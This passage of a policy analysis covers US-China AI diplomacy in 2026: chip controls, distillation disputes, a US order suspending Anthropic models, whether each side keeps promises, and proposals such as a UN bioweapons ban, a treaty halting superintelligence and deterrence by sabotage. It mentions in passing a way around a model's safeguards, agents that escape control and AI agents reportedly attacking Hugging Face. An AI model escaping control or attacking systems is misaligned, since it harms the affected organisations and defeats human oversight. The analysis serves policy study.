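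This approach fits the events of 2026 best. Neither government made the incident channel conditional on a settlement over chips, and neither has publicly withdrawn from it since the new rule. But the separation is fragile because the same people handle both subjects. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury, which leads the American side of the dialogue, had written the November rule with the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Treasury Secretary Bessent can make sure that a new restriction does not surprise his own negotiators, but his Chinese counterparts know that he can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

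Diplomacy may already have slowed enforcement of the chip controls. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump is right, this is the kind of delay that opponents of talks fear, although the relationship at stake was mostly about trade.

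### Copying American models

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer benefit from a rival's computing power without buying the same chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier.

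Outsiders can't easily check these accusations because the American companies hold the account records. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude proves little, as the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. Beijing's complaint of double standards has some merit, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Most of this is a dispute about property, which trade officials could handle. It becomes a safety problem when a copied model has the original's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards. The developer of the copy chooses which of the original's answers to train on, so it can leave out the refusals. The two governments could discuss how to test copied models for missing safeguards without first agreeing on who had stolen what.

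### The request for Mythos

At a Track 2 meeting in Singapore, a Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times report, reports that National Security Council officials were alarmed. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but the summary gives no evidence for this.

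China has a defensive reason to want Anthropic's Mythos, which could help Chinese engineers repair their own networks. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of a powerful model it cannot use. That fear is understandable, since Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

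Anthropic's refusal was reasonable too, since Mythos could find flaws in American software just as easily. But the affair may have harmed Track 2, because American companies have a reason to avoid private meetings if a question asked at one can alarm the White House.

### The June order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

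The government did not explain its concern in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that the restrictions were meant to protect infrastructure.

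On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, while Anthropic worked with the government on wider access to Mythos.

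The order had little direct effect on China, where Anthropic does not sell its models. But it gave Beijing a good example of how safety and containment can be confused. The order excluded people by citizenship, although a person of any nationality could exploit a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Under its terms, a French engineer at Anthropic lost access that an American criminal could have kept. Chatham House argues that such unpredictable restrictions also weaken the trust and shared evidence that countries would need in an AI emergency.

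### Why release limits would cost China more

A joint ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would apply equally to both countries but hurt Chinese companies more. OpenAI and Anthropic could obey it without changing how they make money, while most Chinese developers have built their international business on publishing weights.

The chip controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to publish their models' weights, which is also how a dangerous model would reach criminals. Suppose a bank in Brazil wants a model to answer customers' questions. If it downloads a DeepSeek model, the bank supplies the chips, its customers' data stay in Brazil, and no foreign government can switch the model off. DeepSeek earns little directly, but it gains users, and other companies build products around its model. If the weights had to stay private, DeepSeek would have to run the model for the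 bank. It would need more chips in China, or it would have to rent them abroad, where the November rule now limits it.

The June order made open weights more attractive to foreign customers. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over Anthropic's models as a "kill switch". Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper.

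Some of them also believe in openness for its own sake. In a blog post that spread widely in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was speaking for himself, but Chinese officials who wanted to restrict the release of model weights would have to persuade people like him.

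Washington could reduce the burden on China by licensing foreign data centres to run Chinese models whose developers had agreed to keep dangerous weights private. The risk is that the developers would use the chips to train new models instead. Monitors that distinguish training from inference by a chip's power use could help detect this, once researchers have shown that they work in a full-sized data centre. Sheehan warns that if safety measures are traded for chips, a government would carry out its side half-heartedly. That is less worrying here because anyone could see if a company published the weights.

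### What the companies stand to gain

Companies on both sides of the argument would profit from the policies they recommend. Huang said in April that it would be "a disservice to our country" for American technology companies to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He may be right that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Nvidia also makes money from every chip. The company changed its tone after Huang resigned in November amid a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia created a board committee to oversee export controls and that its new chair acknowledged that national security was reshaping its market.

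Anthropic supports tight chip controls, and in June it repeated its call for a global pause in AI development. Controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and a pause could preserve its lead over them. However, a company's argument deserves more weight when accepting it would cost the company money, as some of Anthropic's positions have. It gave up Chinese customers, and even while protesting against the June order, it maintained that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

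The US government also has a financial interest. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, it raised about $600 million.

The companies may still be right, but these interests give officials a reason to rely on evidence that a competitor did not produce. The British and American government agencies that tested Kimi K3, for example, had no product to sell. CAISI could likewise inspect Anthropic's account records before Washington accuses a Chinese company of copying, although Beijing might not believe an American agency.

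## Can a democracy and a one-party state rely on each other's promises?

Neither government can safely rely on the other's word alone. A new American president can openly abandon the last one's promises, while Chinese officials can break theirs secretly, with little risk of exposure by a newspaper or a court. Research does not support the simple view that democracies keep agreements and autocracies break them. The closest precedent between the two countries, a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking, seems to have held for a year or two before Washington accused China of breaking it.

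### What a broken promise costs a leader

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home. These "audience costs" make a threat more believable, because a bluffing leader would want to avoid them. He suggested that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies, since voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them.

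Fearon was writing about threats in a crisis, and his argument works less well for promises to a rival. American voters might punish a president for backing down to China but may not mind much if he breaks a promise to it. In survey experiments, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that Americans are more forgiving when a president says new information changed his mind. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could cite secret intelligence about Chinese cheating, which voters could not check.

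Autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that party officials or generals can punish a leader if they are able to act together and foreigners can see that they might. She looked at how often the target of a military threat responded with military action, which it is less likely to do if it believes the threat. Targets responded this way about as rarely to single-party states as to democracies, but more often to personalist dictators, whom no one around them can remove.

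China is a single-party state, but Weeks's finding probably fits the China of 2008 better than today's. Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has removed many senior officials and generals. Asia Society reports that he has divided responsibility for AI among several top leaders. That probably leaves nobody in a strong position to hold him to a promise about AI.

Breaking a promise also hurts a leader only if people at home know the promise was made. Xi would lose little by ignoring the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, since the official Chinese account did not mention it. He would lose more by abandoning the incident channel, which his own government announced.

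A leader is more likely to keep an agreement when a violation would probably be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader would gain 10 by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 20 if the violation were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 60%, the expected loss is 12 and the leader keeps the agreement, but at 20% the expected loss falls to 4 and the leader breaks it. Inspections would therefore help most in countries where the press and whistleblowers are least able to expose violations.

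Most of the evidence on which governments keep agreements comes from military alliances. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) found that countries honoured their alliance commitments about three-quarters of the time when a war triggered them. Leeds (2003) then found that democracies were less likely than other countries to break these commitments, but Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found that autocracies became more likely to break their commitments when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, while democracies did not.

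That last result is some comfort to anyone worried about American elections, but it concerns alliances. Allies want each other to succeed, and everyone can see whether an ally has sent troops. An AI agreement would be between rivals and would cover activities that are much easier to hide.

### Reversals and secrets

Beijing still has good reason to worry that a US election could end an agreement. In 2018 Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Seeking approval from two-thirds of the Senate would make an AI agreement harder to reach and would not make it permanent. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty even though the Senate had approved it.

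American AI policy has changed just as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. Three months later, the Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) noted that the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks with China.

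The channel opened in Geneva ended after the change of president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being run by diplomats and White House officials rather than by an agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. This is plausible, though Trump's lack of interest would probably have been enough by itself to end it. The episode suggests that the incident channel should be run by career staff who stay when a president leaves, as the duty officers in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have since the 1980s.

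With China, the greater worry is that it might break a promise in secret. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. By 2018 American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there, and China described its installations as defensive. The word "militarise" was vague enough to allow that dispute, but satellites could at least photograph the islands. A secret AI project could be as hard to detect as the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid for almost two decades.

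Washington would therefore want an agreement to include inspections, while Beijing would want it to require long notice of any withdrawal. Beijing would also be unwise to give up something it could not get back, such as the locations of its data centres, in return for an American promise that might last only until the next election.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On the day he spoke about the islands, Xi also agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so either country could still hack the other's ministries and weapons makers without breaking it.

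China made this promise under pressure. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. The two governments also set up regular meetings between ministers to review complaints.

The best-known measurement of what followed is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted about 60 of their active break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so something else must explain part of it.

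| Possible cause of the fall | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Break-ins fell especially fast in the months around the agreement. | The fall had begun a year earlier. |
| Fear of exposure, criminal charges and sanctions | These began in 2013 and 2014, which fits the timing better. | It is hard to separate from the promise, which the threat of sanctions helped to produce. |
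| Xi's reform of the armed forces and campaign against corruption | Both gave him more control over military hackers, some of whom may have been stealing for private profit. | The main military reorganisation began only at the end of 2015. |
| Better concealment | FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and the remaining hackers were more skilled. | Concealment would have to account for a very large fall. |

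These causes probably worked together. Xi had his own reasons to discipline military hackers, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to do it quickly.

The hacking never stopped completely. Within a month of the agreement, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), accused China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and other organisations, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied it.

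The promise survived an election, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in October 2017. But by late 2018 the United States had imposed tariffs on about half of its imports from China, so China had less to gain from keeping the promise. The two sides could also argue about intent, since the promise allowed a hacker to steal a jet engine design for an air force but not for an airliner manufacturer.

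Kimmel's description of the promise as short-lived and unenforceable is therefore a little harsh. The United States did enforce it for a time by threatening a specific penalty, and private companies could detect violations without help from either government. Private companies could also detect violations of a ban on publishing dangerous model weights, and such a ban would not depend on anyone's intent. Neither would be true of a promise about how the armed forces use AI.

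### Could China carry out an agreement at home?

China already has a system for approving AI models. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires developers of many AI services offered to the public to assess their models and register them before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

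The 31 risks fall into five groups, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". None covers pathogens or loss of control. But the CAC could add tests for these by changing the standard, and hundreds of services have already been through the process. China's AI Safety Governance Framework could supply the content for the new tests. Its second version grades risks by severity and covers loss of control as well as weapons. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks.

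The state also has many ways to make companies obey. In 2020, after Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, criticised regulators in public, they halted the company's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. State-backed investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. If Beijing told DeepSeek not to publish a model's weights, DeepSeek would almost certainly comply.

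But companies do not always do what officials want. Asia Society reports that early government efforts to list the data companies hold met resistance. Registration also covers only services for the public, which leaves out models a company uses internally and anything the armed forces build. The state's power over companies could even make cheating easier, since officials could order a company to help with a secret project and keep quiet about it.

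American testers would have no single counterpart in China, because responsibility for frontier risks is scattered. The CAC has the power to approve models, but it mainly controls information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Much of the technical skill is in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts unveiled in February 2025. The association is a network rather than an agency, and it does not test models, though some of its members do.

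### Could the United States?

The American government has more expertise but less legal power over developers. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the NSA decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and it has no equivalent process for biological risk.

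Even this modest measure had a difficult start. An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump's reason was to protect the American lead over China, according to the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Competition with China was therefore delaying an American response to AI's dangers a week after Trump and Xi had agreed to discuss them.

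The details are also secret. The administration finished its framework for testing models by 1 August but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. If Americans complain that nobody can see how China controls its most dangerous models, they should expect Chinese officials to say the same about the United States.

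CAISI has also had an unsettled year. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results while they put the order into effect. Chinese testers would find it hard to plan a long exchange with an agency whose leadership and freedom to publish change within weeks.

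The US government can act forcefully when it has a suitable law, as it did when it used export controls to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. But export rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain, so they are a weak basis for stopping a company from publishing a model's weights. A company could also argue that such a ban violates its freedom of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech, but it is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights.

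Only Congress could give the US government clear authority to carry out a limit agreed with China. A Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it passed, the government would have that authority.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and a House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the House version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The administration has also been fighting state rules in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress cancelled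 state laws without replacing them, the United States would lose some of the few binding rules it could point to in talks, such as California's requirement to report serious incidents.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump could veto a bill, and he said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong rules. Until a law passes, an American promise about what companies will do depends largely on their consent.

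### Who runs the talks?

China's Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May, but trade officials held it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York, meeting Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The article is about trade and mentions AI only in one short sentence at the end.

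This suggests that both governments see the dialogue partly as a way to keep the economic relationship steady. Bessent and He also have easy access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva lacked. The June order gives the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws and in designing the tests for frontier models, which makes it a more natural choice than it looks. Still, Asia Society notes that AI is not the Treasury's traditional field and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched.

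He Lifeng's position is weaker. He is responsible for finance and trade, while other leaders oversee the CAC, industrial policy and science, and the armed forces report through a separate chain. He could agree that Chinese companies will test models for biological risk, but colleagues of equal or higher rank would have to enforce that commitment.

Neither delegation could carry out a promise about military AI, such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen. Camp and Bachman recommended a separate official dialogue on the subject, but the defence ministries would have to take part, and China has often broken off contact between the two armed forces during disputes.

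### Would cooperation help a repressive state?

The moral objection to working with China on AI safety is that its government uses the same technology against its own people. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. The system behind the app flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others there may amount to crimes against humanity.

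Cooperation could make this worse in two ways. It could give the Communist Party respectability as a responsible guardian of AI, and it could give its police and censors better tools. Some safety techniques would be useful to them:

| Shared technique | Use for safety | Use for repression |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that make a model refuse requests | Blocking help with a pathogen | Blocking questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square |
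| Watermarks that show where AI content came from | Exposing a fraudster's fake video | Tracing the person who made a satirical one |
| Warnings about dangerous users | Stopping a planned attack | Identifying a critic whom the police call a terrorist |
| Sandboxes for AI agents | Stopping an agent from escaping | Little obvious use |

Some Chinese proposals are risky. Xiao suggests compatible watermarking and coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. Both would help against fraud, but Chinese police have treated true reports as "rumours", as they did with early warnings about COVID-19. American officials who agreed to fight disinformation jointly might unintentionally endorse this practice.

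The word "safety" is part of the problem because its Chinese equivalent, *anquan*, also means security, which in official use includes the security of the Party's rule. A joint statement in favour of "AI safety" could therefore appear to approve of the CAC's political tests as well as its technical ones. Naming specific dangers in the statement would avoid this, since a text about pathogens and AI agents that escape human control is hard to cite in defence of censorship.

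The best reply to the whole objection is to keep the scope narrow. The two governments could compare sandboxes, screen DNA orders and warn each other of accidents without discussing disinformation or the identity of ordinary users. They could share the design of a biological test without sharing the filter that blocks the answers. American help with filtering would probably add little to what China's experienced censors can already do, but that is a poor reason to offer it.

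The worry about respectability is harder to answer, because any summit gives both leaders some respectability. But an epidemic would also harm people in China, including those the government persecutes. The United States also criticised Soviet repression while negotiating with the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to let Soviet Jews emigrate while the two were negotiating the INF Treaty.

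The risk is that American officials will stop raising the subject to protect the talks. That did not happen in Geneva, where they complained about China's misuse of AI. Geopolitechs thinks they were probably referring to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Both governments still wanted to keep talking.

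## What stronger agreements have been proposed, and who would have to join?

The United States and China could start work on a stronger agreement alone, but they would need other countries to join to complete it, because a dangerous model can be built anywhere with enough chips. Three proposals show how far an agreement might go. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with a ban on AI-made biological weapons and add verification and global alerts later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others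 through AI. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

| | Amodei | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons; testing standards follow. | Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations or does research towards superintelligence. | No state tries to dominate the others through AI. |
| Who checks | Governments, with systems they have yet to design | A technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies | Each state's own spies |
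| Penalty | None announced | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres |
| Weakest assumption | Governments that accept the ban will also accept verification. | Leaders will come to fear superintelligence more than they fear falling behind. | Each state can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary progress. |

### Amodei's three steps

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Speaking by video, Amodei said the two main dangers were misuse and models that advance beyond their developers' control. He considered both too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries.

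Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the clearest account of his plan. Countries would first make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as the ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for assessing frontier models and checking each other's commitments. Finally, they would adopt common standards for testing models and a way to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.

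The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, whether or not AI helped to make them. The first step would therefore add little unless it also required governments to regulate AI companies. The UN Security Council set a precedent in 2004, when its Resolution 1540 ordered every country to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could order every government to make AI companies test their models for biological risk. It would bind all UN members without a treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

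Three of those five have reservations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's delegate wanted each country to decide on its own controls, with talks held only among governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against terrorists who misuse AI, but attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and defended open source (Xinhua). All three might accept a resolution modelled on 1540, because each government would write and enforce its own law. The United States would still have to regulate its companies, which Trump has resisted.

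The second step is the hardest. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried and failed to add verification to the treaty between 1995 and 2001, and Amodei's plan would have them check AI models as well as laboratories. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks AI arms control of the kind Anthropic wants may be essential but will be difficult to achieve (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

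Washington and Beijing have started with alerts instead, agreeing on the incident channel two days after Amodei spoke. Starting there makes sense because a government can send a warning without first agreeing on what to ban or how to inspect it. Other speakers at the Council also gave priority to incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which the US-China channel still lacks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted secure lines that would include operators of critical infrastructure as well as governments.

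Amodei's plan would also suit his company because, as Roytburg points out, a few rich companies could most easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification. At the same meeting, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, which the July attack had hit, proposed instead that companies share complete records of what their agents do. He also wanted more open-source AI so that a few companies and countries would not control it all. Publishing those records would help defenders everywhere, although it might also show attackers which methods worked.

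### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much computing such an AI would take, so the treaty sets its limits low.

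The table shows the limits and how long 16 H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take to reach them. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and any larger group of chips could operate only in a monitored data centre.

| Activity | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list | 18 days to 5 years |
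| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | More than 6 months |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running the models they already have, but they could not train another model like DeepSeek-R1.

Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a small team can test an idea without a large data centre, and AI can increasingly do some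 of the work.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could add others. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeded a limit without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This would remove the need to prove intent, which was one of the problems with the 2015 promise on commercial hacking. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and would disrupt the project if those failed.

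Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has large drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. They justify the proposal by saying that many experts see a chance of around 10% that AI causes human extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. These figures are opinions, and a government that thought the true figure was one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to accept such large drawbacks.

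Another objection is that governments could abuse powers to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty the first superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. If not, the treaty would create a real danger of repression to prevent a concentration of power that is only speculative.

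The draft may also soon be out of date. It mainly restricts training because controls on running models would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI could do much of the work of developing AI. Amodei told the Security Council that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Writing code is only part of research, but his statement suggests that an agreement reached in 2027 or later might also need controls on running models.

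Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. The first stage would be transparency and confidence-building, and the AI dialogue could contribute to both.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) have proposed a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would damage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try to build such AI.

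The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw. Neither superpower could gain by launching its missiles first, because the other would still have enough left to retaliate. But sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI project succeeds, so a worried government has a reason to hurry.

A plan to protect an AI project from sabotage makes a later attack less attractive, but it can also give a rival a reason to attack now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing believes an American project has a 30% chance of giving the United States a dominance that would do China 100 units of harm. Sabotage now would have an 80% chance of stopping the project, but retaliation would do China 20 units of harm. The attack would prevent an expected 24 units, slightly more than the retaliation would cause. If the Americans plan to move the project underground next year, which would cut the chance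 of successful sabotage to 40%, an attack after the move would prevent only 12 units, less than the retaliation would cause.

The threat also fails if the Americans don't know how Beijing sees their project. If they thought Beijing put the chance at 20%, they would expect it to hold back, because sabotage would save only 16, and the attack would surprise them. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states might miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack because of one that had not happened. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote that nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack, and that the attacker could not be sure of success.

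*Superintelligence Strategy* has been accused of recommending attacks on other countries' data centres. It replies that it is describing a situation that "may soon exist", much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without recommending nuclear war. It also suggests ways to make the situation safer, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict might escalate. These measures would reduce the harm from an attack, but neither side could use them to learn whether the other was about to seize dominance.

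A government could also mistake an accident for sabotage. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing might have thought Washington was sabotaging a Chinese project. The more seriously both governments took the threat of sabotage, the more they would need the incident channel.

Threats of sabotage seem more likely to provoke a conflict than to prevent one, at least while each side knows so little about the other's projects. They would be less dangerous if combined with inspections and a written limit. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also allows members to disrupt a project as a last resort, but it sets a numerical limit for judging projects and provides a process for settling disputes first.

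### Would two countries be enough?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A bilateral agreement could therefore usefully delay superintelligence, but it could not prevent it indefinitely.

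France is an example of a third developer. Its leading AI company, Mistral, publishes many of its models' weights. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September that every region should have its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves. So France supports oversight but would probably resist rules that kept Europe permanently behind.

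How many countries have to join depends on the measure:

| Measure | Who has to take part | What happens if others stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about escaped AI agents | The United States and China at first | Victims in other countries may hear nothing. |
| A ban on publishing dangerous model weights | Every country with a capable developer | Someone else publishes a similar model. |
| Tracking of new AI chips | Chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and countries that host data centres | Inspectors lose track of chips. |
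| A halt to superintelligence | Every country that could train a frontier model | The next-best developer continues. |

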